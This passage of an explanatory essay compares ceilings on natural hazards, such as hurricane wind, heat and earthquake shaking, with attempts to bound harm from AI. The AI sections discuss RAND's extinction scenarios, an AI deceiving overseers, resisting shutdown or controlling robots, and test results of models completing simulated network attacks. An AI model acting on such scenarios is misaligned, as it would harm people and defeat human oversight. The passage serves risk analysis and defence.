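Buoys, satellites and weather balloons also measure its inputs, which are temperatures, humidity and pressure. Two analysts with the same data and formula should get nearly the same answer, whereas a PMP depends much more on the analyst's judgement. The two published wind-speed limits for Melissa differ by less than 2%.

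Scientists can also test the theory often, because about 90 tropical cyclones form each year and around half reach hurricane strength. When storms have exceeded the wind speed limit, researchers have looked for missing physics, whereas a storm that exceeds a PMP usually becomes the basis for a higher PMP. Researchers did change the definition of superintensity, which made the excess smaller, but they derived the new limit from the energy budget rather than raising the old one to cover the strongest storm.

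The theory also gives a separate limit for each place, including places with no recorded hurricanes. Masters adjusts Emanuel's values for recent warming and, for the most favourable tenth of conditions, gives limits of 103 m/s for New Orleans, 50 m/s for New York and 35 m/s for Boston. A fast storm from the south can still reach Boston with winds above the local limit, so planners there also need the limit for the warmer water such a storm crosses.

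In 2015, Lin and Emanuel calculated a potential intensity of 132 m/s for the Persian Gulf, where nobody has ever observed a tropical cyclone. The strongest storm in their simulations reached 115 m/s and had a return period of about 30,000 years. The 132 m/s limit is far above Hurricane Patricia's world record, and nobody has been able to test the theory against a real storm over such hot water.

Potential intensity is an approximate limit, even where the theory is well tested. The force of wind on a building grows with the square of the wind speed, so a wind 10% above the calculated limit would exert 21% more force. A designer who relies on potential intensity therefore needs a safety margin above it.

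## Which other hazards have a physical limit, and have those limits held?

Like hurricane wind, summer heat and ground shaking have physical limits that scientists can estimate roughly. The limit on heat has held fairly well outside deserts, and no known earthquake has tested the limit on shaking. Seismologists based the maximum earthquake size they assumed for northeastern Japan mainly on past earthquakes, and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake far exceeded it.

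### Heat

When the 2021 heatwave exceeded the upper limits that statisticians had estimated from temperature records, researchers looked for a physical limit instead. *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land* (Zhang and Boos, 2023) argues that rising air ends heatwaves. The ground heats the air above it until it is buoyant enough to rise several kilometres. Clouds then form, rain falls and the surface cools.

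To find the temperature at which this happens, they use moist static energy, which is the sum of the air's heat, the latent heat in its vapour and the energy of its height. Rising air keeps this total nearly constant. Surface air can therefore rise freely once its total matches that of saturated air at the 500 hPa level, about 5.7 km up, where the pressure is roughly half that at sea level. Setting the two totals equal gives the cap:

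maximum temperature = T₅₀₀ + (L/c) · (q*₅₀₀ − q) + (g/c) · (z₅₀₀ − z)

T₅₀₀ is the temperature at the 500 hPa level, q*₅₀₀ is the most vapour the air there can hold, and q is the vapour in the surface air. z₅₀₀ and z are the heights of the 500 hPa level and the surface. L/c is about 2.5°C for each gram of vapour per kilogram of air, and g/c is 9.8°C per kilometre.

Suppose the air at 5.8 km is at −9°C and can hold 3.9 grams of vapour per kilogram. The formula then caps the surface air temperature at sea level at about 42°C if that air holds 6 grams of vapour per kilogram, and at 57°C if it holds none.

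Satellites and weather balloons measure the temperature aloft. Zhang and Boos compared the cap with summer temperatures over land between 40°N and 65°N and found that few days exceeded it. Rain also tended to increase on the hottest day of the year and peak the day after, as the theory predicts.

The theory also explains much of what happened in three record heatwaves. The table compares the hottest day of each with the hottest day of another year in the same region.

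| Heatwave | Compared with | Rise in cap (°C) | Rise in temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest, 2021 | 2006 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Western Europe, 2019 | 2003 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Western Russia, 2010 | 2021 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

In 2021 the air aloft was only 2.2°C warmer than in 2006, but each degree of warming aloft raises the cap on surface temperature by about two degrees, partly because warmer air can hold more vapour. European air was moister in 2019 than in 2003, which kept the temperature further below the cap. In Russia, parched soil had dried the surface air and brought its temperature closer to the cap.

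#### How hot could Paris get?

Noyelle, Zhang and Yiou (2023), in *Maximal reachable temperatures for Western Europe in current climate*, calculated upper limits on temperature for eight cities, using the upper-air conditions of 25 July 2019 and the driest summer surface air since 1940. They also fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to each city's record, allowing for warming. The figures below are in °C, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

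| City | Reached in July 2019 | Statistical endpoint | Physical cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 41.4 | 40.8 (40.0–47.2) | 46.6 (45.2–54.6) |
| Lille | 39.7 | 39.2 (38.3–48.5) | 47.1 (45.0–55.0) |
| Cologne | 40.2 | 42.1 (39.6–48.4) | 48.4 (45.9–55.5) |
| London | 35.6 | 42.9 (36.3–51.0) | 48.6 (46.9–56.0) |

The temperatures are averages over squares about 50 km across, so single weather stations can record higher ones. For Paris and Lille, the central statistical estimate of the maximum is too low, because a higher temperature had already occurred. The physical caps are much higher than any temperature people there have experienced, so past temperatures don't rule them out.

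In June 2026 another heatwave set preliminary national records of 41.5°C in Germany, 40.8°C in the Czech Republic and 37°C in Denmark, according to The Straits Times' *Temperature records shattered in Europe as deadly heatwave shifts east* (2026). All three are below the central caps for the eight cities, which range from 45.4 to 50.1°C. The comparison is rough because the cap depends on the air aloft on the day.

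#### Where the cap fails

Nicolas and Hotz (2026), in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*, found that the cap is too high for very dry air. The formula assumes that rising air forms cloud before it reaches the 500 hPa level. Very dry air doesn't, so it cools by 9.8°C per kilometre all the way up. In the example above, it would become buoyant at about 48°C, or a degree or two higher by a more exact formula, rather than 57°C. The upper ends of the city ranges are too high for the same reason. Nicolas and Hotz put the dry limit at 50.5°C for the warmest upper air in that study.

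According to Zhang and Boos, the higher cap can hold if surface air only has to trigger clouds somewhere above the 500 hPa level. But that requires the layer of air stirred by surface heating to stay below that level. In nearly all the cases that exceeded the dry limit, the layer reached that level.

Those cases are a small share of summer days, all in arid regions such as the high plateaus of the American West and the deserts of central Asia. Balloon measurements there show temperatures up to 5°C above the dry limit. The stirred layer is deep enough for the ground to heat the air at 500 hPa, so T₅₀₀ is no longer an independent input. Nicolas and Hotz don't know what stops the warming in such places.

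The theory does worse for humid heat, which is especially dangerous to people. In *Atmospheric stability sets maximum moist heat and convection in the midlatitudes*, Li and Tamarin-Brodsky (2025) found that the yearly peak in the moist static energy of surface air exceeded the 500 hPa limit at more than 96% of the places they examined. A warm layer one or two kilometres up often acts as a lid, so heat and moisture build up underneath it long after the air above has become unstable. They propose a limit based on the strength of the lid instead.

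The cap seems useful for ordinary summer heat in moderately humid regions, as long as planners allow a margin of several degrees. Nicolas and Hotz accept that it matches the average hottest day of the year across midlatitude land, but cite local heatwaves that exceeded it by more than 5°C.

### Ground shaking at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the designated site for an underground store of American high-level nuclear waste. In 1998 a large team estimated how strongly earthquakes might shake it. The store had to be safe for 10,000 years, so analysts later extended the estimates to an annual probability of 1 in 100 million, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance over that period. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the results:

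| Annual probability | Peak acceleration (multiples of gravity) | Peak velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 | 13 |

No earthquake record shows shaking as strong as that in the bottom row, and most qualified seismologists thought it physically impossible. Analysts had used a distribution with no upper limit, so the estimated shaking kept growing as the probability shrank. A large earthquake strikes near the site about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years, and the shaking varies from one such earthquake to the next. An annual probability of 1 in 100 million therefore corresponds to shaking that only one in every 1,000 to 2,000 of these earthquakes would exceed.

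#### What the rock can transmit

Rock has a finite strength, so a seismic wave that strains it too far cracks or permanently deforms it, which uses up energy the wave would otherwise carry onward. The seismologist D. J. Andrews used this to calculate a limit by simulating an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the fault beside the mountain and moved the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice the largest known slip in any comparable earthquake.

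If the rock were perfectly elastic, this earthquake would shake the store horizontally at up to 4.3 m/s. When Andrews allowed the rock to yield, the figure fell to 3.6 m/s. Even more extreme assumptions about stress and friction could raise the elastic figure by a third, to about 5.8 m/s, which is less than half of the 13 m/s in the table. Other researchers checked the calculation with their own computer codes.

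Underground nuclear tests have shaken nearby rock at 5 to 10 m/s, faster than Andrews's limit, but explosions produce a very different kind of wave from earthquakes. His limit applies to earthquakes on this fault and to the rock at this site, so engineers can't use it for a site with stronger rock.

#### Evidence from rocks that haven't fallen

Hanks and colleagues distinguish shaking that cannot occur from shaking that has not occurred. For the second kind, researchers studied boulders balanced precariously on the mountainside and estimated how much shaking would topple them. The chance that such a boulder is still standing is:

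chance of survival = e^(−years standing × annual probability of toppling)

Suppose a boulder has stood for 100,000 years and shaking of 2 m/s would topple it. If such shaking came once in 20,000 years on average, the boulder would have had a 0.7% chance of surviving, so the shaking is probably rarer than that. This inference is weaker if erosion left the boulder precarious only recently, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how its stability had changed.

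They also examined volcanic rock inside the mountain that is full of small cavities. They crushed samples to find how much strain the rock could take. The rock underground was undamaged, so shaking had not exceeded that strain.

The slopes gave a simpler check. One nuclear test had knocked 2 to 4 metres off a nearby cliff, as much as erosion would remove at Yucca Mountain in 200,000 to 400,000 years. If earthquakes had shaken the mountain that hard, boulders should be piled up below its cliffs. Researchers found less than half the volume of boulders that ordinary erosion should have produced in 100,000 years.

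Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 estimates were much too high, even at annual probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Shaking at those probabilities is below Andrews's limit, so rock strength can't explain that part of the correction. The boulders are most informative at those probabilities. The physical limit rules out stronger shaking that the estimates treated as possible but too rare for 100,000 years of boulder survival to be useful evidence. Together, the boulders and the limit make a strong case that the estimates were too high, although no earthquake has tested the limit itself.

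### Earthquake size off Japan

Before 2011, seismologists expected earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 off the Tohoku coast, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. Some thought the largest possible might be about 8.5. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0 or 9.1. An increase of one unit in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The earthquake and its tsunami killed almost 20,000 people.

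Magnitude depends on how much of the fault slips and how far:

magnitude = ⅔ × [log₁₀(rigidity × area × slip) − 9.1]

With a typical rigidity of 40 billion pascals, 4 metres of slip over a fault area of 100 by 100 km gives magnitude 8.1. The 2011 rupture covered about 300 by 200 km. If we assume an average slip of 15 metres, the formula gives 9.0.

The expected maximum was too low partly because seismologists treated the fault as a row of segments that would break separately. *Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake Need Not Have Been a Surprise* explains that several segments sometimes break together, which makes a much larger earthquake.

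A rule from 1980 seemed to support the low figure, but the giant Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 broke it more than six years before Tohoku. In the short record available in 1980, magnitude 9 earthquakes had happened only where a young plate was sinking quickly, so seismologists used a plate's age and speed to predict the maximum earthquake magnitude. The physical explanation was that young plates are more buoyant and press harder against the plate above. The plate off Tohoku is old, which suggested a lower maximum there.

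People often estimate the maximum earthquake size from the historical record, which systematically gives too low a figure, according to Kagan and Jackson (2013) in *Tohoku earthquake*. The bias shrinks as the record grows. In the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the fault slipped by as much as 60 to 80 metres near the trench, according to Lay and Kanamori (2011) in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*. The plates converge at roughly 8 cm a year, so that much slip takes about 750 to 1,000 years to build up, and a century of instrument readings could easily contain no such earthquake.

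One method did point towards a larger earthquake. National Geographic (2011) reported that Yasutaka Ikeda of the University of Tokyo had compared how fast the plates were being squeezed with how fast earthquakes released the strain. The past century had too few earthquakes to release all of it, so he suggested that larger ones might come. Like potential intensity, this method uses a budget, but the budget limits the total slip over centuries, not the size of one earthquake. The method also gave no date, and Ikeda didn't expect such an earthquake in his lifetime.

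### When should we trust a ceiling?

The table compares these limits with the two from earlier sections.

| Ceiling | What it rests on | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Probable maximum precipitation | Largest recorded storms, scaled up | A few storms have exceeded it |
| Hurricane wind | Energy budget | Mostly held, with small excesses |
| Midlatitude heat | Energy of rising air | Holds on average, with local excesses above 5°C |
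| Shaking at Yucca Mountain | Strength of rock and stress on the fault | Not yet tested |
| Magnitude off Tohoku | Past earthquakes | Failed in 2011 |

Scientists can derive a hazard's upper limit from a conserved quantity, such as energy, or estimate it from the record of past events. An energy budget avoids the gaps in that record, but conservation of energy alone usually gives a limit too high to be useful. To get a lower one, scientists have to add an assumption about what stops the process, for example that rising air stops the warming in a heatwave, and that assumption can be wrong.

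Some of the inputs to these limits have been measured. Balloons measure the air above a heatwave, and engineers tested rock from Yucca Mountain in a laboratory. The stress on a fault ten kilometres down is much harder to determine, so Andrews assumed that the earthquake released nearly all of it.

One test of a limit is whether it has survived cases that weren't used to set it. The 1980 rule for earthquakes fitted the data behind it well and had a plausible explanation, so only new earthquakes could show that it was wrong. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake did, and there was still time to revise the maximum for Japan before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

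A physical limit is more useful to designers when it is close to plausible events. If the surface air is completely dry, the Zhang and Boos formula gives London a maximum temperature of 55.8°C, which is about 20°C above what the city reached in July 2019 and too high to be much use to a hospital designer. The limit at Yucca Mountain was more useful because it ruled out most of the shaking that engineers would otherwise have had to design for.

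A physical limit on a hazard does not necessarily limit the damage. A cap on air temperature doesn't cap deaths, which also depend on humidity, housing and how long the heat lasts. At Yucca Mountain, the main concern has always been that groundwater will corrode the waste canisters and carry radioactive material away, which could happen without an earthquake.

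## Is there a ceiling on the harm that AI could enable?

The harm that AI could enable has a ceiling, because the world has a finite number of people and finite wealth. But that ceiling is far too high to help anyone choose safeguards, much like Gilman's rainfall depth that no storm could exceed. The lower ceilings that people propose depend mostly on the time, materials, people and access that a harmful act needs, and AI could weaken several of these limits.

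### What might have a limit

People who say that AI harm has a limit may mean a limit on what an AI system can do, how fast its effects spread, how many people or assets it can reach, or the total loss. A limit on one of these doesn't necessarily limit the others.

Meteorologists have a formula for the maximum wind speed of a hurricane, but nobody has one for the maximum ability of an AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. That judgement applies only to those systems, and developers keep releasing more capable ones.

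Physics limits how fast software can spread, but a signal in an optical fibre can reach the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so the limit is too high to be useful to a defender.

A limit on exposure is more useful, because the total loss can't exceed the number of people or assets exposed times the greatest loss for each. If 10 million computers run a flawed program and each failure costs at most $500, the total is at most $5 billion. But if one of those computers controls a power station, its failure could cost far more than $500, so the $5 billion limit may not hold.

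### War deaths and the size of humanity

War deaths also have a ceiling, since no war can kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It scales each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become about 228 million.

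They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths. The shape parameter ξ was about 1.59, compared with roughly 0.1 for daily rainfall. On this curve, a conflict ten times rarer is about 40 times as deadly. When ξ is above 1, the distribution has an infinite mean, so the average of an ever longer record would grow without limit. That is impossible if the number of deaths has a ceiling.

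Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming each death toll Y into a new number Z that has no ceiling:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

H is the world population and L is the threshold of 145,000. For ordinary wars, Z nearly equals Y. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit.

| Deaths, scaled to 2015 (Y) | Share of humanity | Transformed value (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 228 million (Second World War) | 3% | 231 million |
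| 1.35 billion (China's Three Kingdoms wars) | 19% | 1.50 billion |
| 3.6 billion | 50% | 4.99 billion |
| 7.13 billion | 99% | 33.2 billion |

The first two rows are real conflicts, and the second is the deadliest on record by this measure. The transformation matters much more in the other two rows, where there are no data. The fitted ξ was 1.587 before the transformation and 1.592 after it, a difference far smaller than the error in either figure. As with rainfall, the record is consistent with either a distant limit or no limit.

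The ceiling makes a meaningful average possible. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the curve to Z and converted the result back into deaths. For conflicts above the threshold, the mean was 36.9 million scaled deaths, about twice the 17.7 million found by averaging the record directly. With other thresholds, the ratio between the two means ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. The ceiling's exact height matters little, since raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the mean by only 9%.

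Most of this mean comes from wars of a size that has never occurred. The fitted parameters imply that only about one large conflict in 200 would kill more than 19% of humanity, but that such conflicts account for roughly 60% of the mean. This is a long extrapolation from poor data. The death toll of China's An Lushan rebellion, usually put at 13 million, could be ten times too high. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10% of the observations, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few conflicts, but the test wouldn't detect whether historians tended to exaggerate the death tolls of ancient wars.

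Cirillo and Taleb note that their method would suit other losses with a distant physical or economic limit. Harm from AI has such a limit, but there is no comparable record of large AI disasters to fit a curve to. Even for war, the ceiling is much more useful to someone who needs an average, such as an insurer, than to someone deciding what a safeguard must withstand.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

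In its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether anything would stop an AI system from killing everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

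The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely dispersed for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. This is the firmest of the three results because it depends on the number of warheads, which people can count. That number can change, though, and was several times larger in the 1980s.

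RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Communities would isolate themselves, so to kill everyone the AI would need some way of reaching them. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died.

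Of the routes considered, climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, but industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls their mass production "a true extinction threat" but describes AI's role in it as unclear. Someone would have to produce these gases on an enormous scale without being noticed or stopped.

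In all three routes, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without them. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This is useful work on logistics, but it doesn't give planners a usable ceiling. Extinction is an extreme threshold, and a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would fall well short of it. The team also examined three routes, one at a time. As with a storm catalogue, a missing route can only make the danger look too small. The team acknowledges that an attacker might combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

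The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, made a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction slowly by any method. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population.

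The distinction between killing people and controlling them is good, but the example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already invaded with a large army, which then occupied the country. An AI would need some equivalent. One commenter on the piece replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, so a criticism about loss of control is partly about a different question.

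### The logistical argument and its replies

Many people who doubt that AI will cause sudden catastrophes rely on a more general version of RAND's obstacles. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will affect society slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view that a long causal chain connects a more capable model to its effects, and that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says they separate methods, applications and adoption, each with its own timescale.

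The argument that AI will be adopted slowly fits a hospital that has to buy, test and approve a system before using it. It fits an attacker less well, because a criminal group can skip the approvals. Slow adoption may even help attackers if the hospital takes years to install AI defences while the group uses new models immediately.

The logistical argument makes several claims about what large harms require, and the replies to them differ in strength.

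Physical destruction requires materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell and governments can track. AI doesn't create materials out of nothing, so the need for them is a strong limit on this kind of harm. It doesn't limit harms that need only computers, such as fraud or attacks on software.

Making something dangerous usually takes skilled work and repeated failures. AI can supply some of the skill, but it can't remove the physical steps. Suppose a project needs 12 months of expert work and 6 months of production. If AI cuts the expert work to one month, the total falls from 18 months to 7. Even if AI made the expert work instant, production would still take 6 months. However, easier access to expertise also lets more groups try, and the production time doesn't limit how many do.

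An attacker has to gain access to each target, which takes effort when the targets are all different. But millions of organisations run the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them. Software is also easy to copy, so an attack that works on the first target may take little extra effort to use on the next thousand.

Large plots take time, and the longer they run, the more chances other people have to notice them. This is probably the best general reason to expect large plots to fail, but it depends on somebody watching and being able to recognise what they see. An AI that could deceive its overseers would make both less likely.

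Most large undertakings need many workers, some of whom may limit the harm by refusing to help or by telling others. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI could steal money and hire people who don't know what they are working on. Robots could also eventually do some of the work. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if manufacturers applied them properly. In another study, RAND imagined an AI in control of robots, drones, and water and power systems.

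One reliable obstacle is enough to block a route to harm, because an attacker has to complete every step. But a ceiling on harm requires a reliable obstacle on every route, including those nobody has thought of.

Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle also understates the risk if one ability, such as skill at deceiving people, helps with several of them. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles, the chance of overcoming all five is 1 in 100,000. If a single ability decided all five, the chance would be 1 in 10. Engineers estimating floods face the same problem, because wet soil and full reservoirs tend to occur together.

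A logistical limit does badly on the tests for trusting a physical limit. It rests mainly on what past attackers failed to do, and AI changes the conditions under which they failed.

### How the limit depends on the type of harm

Logistics limits some harms much more than others:

| Type of harm | Example | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading | Pandemic, malware | People or machines that can still catch it, and the speed of the response |
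| Limited by production | Physical destruction | Materials, factories and delivery |
| Gradual | Years of fraud, or people slowly handing over decisions | How long it continues before someone stops it |

Halving the supply roughly halves the damage from a harm limited by production, but the starting amount hardly matters when a harm spreads by itself. If malware starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every hour, it reaches 10 million machines in about 23 hours. Starting with 1,000 machines would save the attacker only about 10 hours. In practice, the spread slows as uninfected machines become scarce, and owners can disconnect or repair theirs. The useful limits are therefore how many machines are exposed and how quickly people respond. Defenders can improve both, for example by using more varied software.

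When harm is gradual, there is no single event whose maximum size anyone could estimate. Suppose AI-assisted fraud takes 0.2% of the world's output every year. No single year would look like a catastrophe, but after 20 years the losses would add up to 4% of a year's output. A safeguard designed only for the largest possible event would miss these losses.

### Worst-case cyber losses

Insurers have tried harder than most to estimate the cost of extreme computer attacks, because one attack can produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on the American power grid leaves 93 million people without electricity. It estimated the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, which assumes more damage and a longer blackout. In 2023 Lloyd's published another scenario, in which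 an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That is about 3% of one year's world output, slightly less than the loss from the invented fraud above.

Neither figure is a maximum. The analysts assumed that the attack succeeds and then chose how far it spreads and how long recovery takes. A simple version of such a calculation is:

loss = organisations affected × daily loss for each × days of disruption

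If 500,000 firms each lose $20,000 a day for five days, the total is $50 billion. If recovery takes 20 days, it is $200 billion. A software supplier has a known number of customers, which puts a fairly clear limit on how many firms are affected but not on how long the disruption lasts. Recovery may take longer when there are more victims, if they all need the same few specialists. This calculation also leaves out losses to firms that depend on the victims.

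Insurance contracts cap what an insurer pays, but someone else bears the rest of the loss. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, the insurer Swiss Re classes "extreme cyber accumulation" among the systemic risks that by definition exceed what private companies can carry. That limit reflects the industry's capital, and the possible loss could be far larger.

Estimates for AI are at an earlier stage. In 2026, the analytics firm CyberCube published a framework that sets six families of AI events against eleven types of insurance policy. Hinton (2026) explains in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* that the firm left every square of the grid blank because each insurer has to work out whether its own policies would pay. Some of the events involve no attacker and no breach, so the older cyber scenarios may not cover them. G7 finance ministers have also approved exercises on AI attacks against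 banks. Sellers (2026) notes in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the planned scenarios closely resemble those that insurers have modelled for years. Rehearsing them is sensible, but they are a poor guide to how large a loss from a new kind of event could be.

### Computing power as a ceiling

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and the world has a finite supply of chips and electricity. Computing power, or "compute", might therefore limit what AI can do. The usual measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

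But developers keep getting more out of each computing operation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in what models can do. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI for shared limits on AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

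Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. After three years, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that needs 216 times as many today.

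In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. That weakens the inference about today's best models, but it delays the problem only briefly if the sixfold trend continues.

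Better algorithms don't make compute irrelevant, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, ten times as much research labour with no extra compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress but never stops it. The research group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli's correction for extra compute reduces that share to less than half.

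Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone with a small cluster would then gain much less than the sixfold average suggests. Davidson thinks this probably has little effect on the overall pace of AI progress, but it could matter more for a limit intended to restrain people with few chips.

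A limit on one stage of training can also miss gains from another. Models first learn to predict text, then improve through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Compute still limits how large a model developers can train and how many copies they can run at once. But on Epoch AI's estimate, a compute limit would have to fall about sixfold every year to hold ability constant.

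## Can AI safety decisions rest on an assumed worst case?

An assumed worst case can support an AI safety decision for a few months, but not for decades as a PMP can for a dam, because new AI models keep exceeding the highest ability that testers have seen. No practice in AI works exactly like the PMP, though developers come close when they argue that a model cannot cause a given harm. Forecasts of rare model behaviour and insurance policy limits resemble it in some respects.

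### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one type, the inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if it ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

The argument starts with a red team, a group of people who think like attackers and list the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. They design proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out any of those plans. The developer then trains the model to do these tasks as well as it can, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also show that this training reliably reveals what the model can do, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as people use it. *Safety case template for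 frontier AI* (2024) applies this structure to cyberattacks.

Meteorologists calculate probable maximum precipitation (PMP) by scaling up the largest recorded storms. Testers estimate an AI model's worst case similarly, starting from its best performance and allowing for better training. Their estimate can be too low if the red team overlooks a plan, just as a PMP can be too low if a large storm is missing from the record.

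However, an engineer uses a PMP to design a spillway, while a developer can use an inability argument to release a model without safeguards against the harm it is judged unable to cause. If the developer's estimate is too low, there may be no protection at all.

A small number of test runs can also mislead. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of attempts. It has a 54% chance of failing all 12 test runs, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

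Better models can erase a safety margin quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which might have looked like a comfortable margin. The company's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 and also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had passed.

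Developers can't prevent this simply by not teaching their models to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks skill at computer attacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. An inability argument is therefore most convincing when a model fails the tests by a wide margin, and the developer has to repeat them whenever the model or its tools improve.

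### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to people who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to estimate what the tests will miss.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a refusal may have a small chance of producing something dangerous. Jones and colleagues measure that chance, p, for every test query and convert it into a score:

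score = −ln(−ln p)

The chance can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb used a similar transformation for war deaths. Jones and colleagues then assume that the scores have a light tail, which gives a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds, and the developer has tested only the first 1,000 queries.

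| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a dangerous answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 1 in 2.2 |

The fitted chance of a failure always approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. The method therefore never gives a reassuring maximum, but it can indicate how many queries a model can answer before a failure becomes likely. In this respect it is closer to the 2024 definition of PMP, which specifies a probability, than to the traditional one.

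Many small chances can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 99.3%.

#### How accurate are the forecasts?

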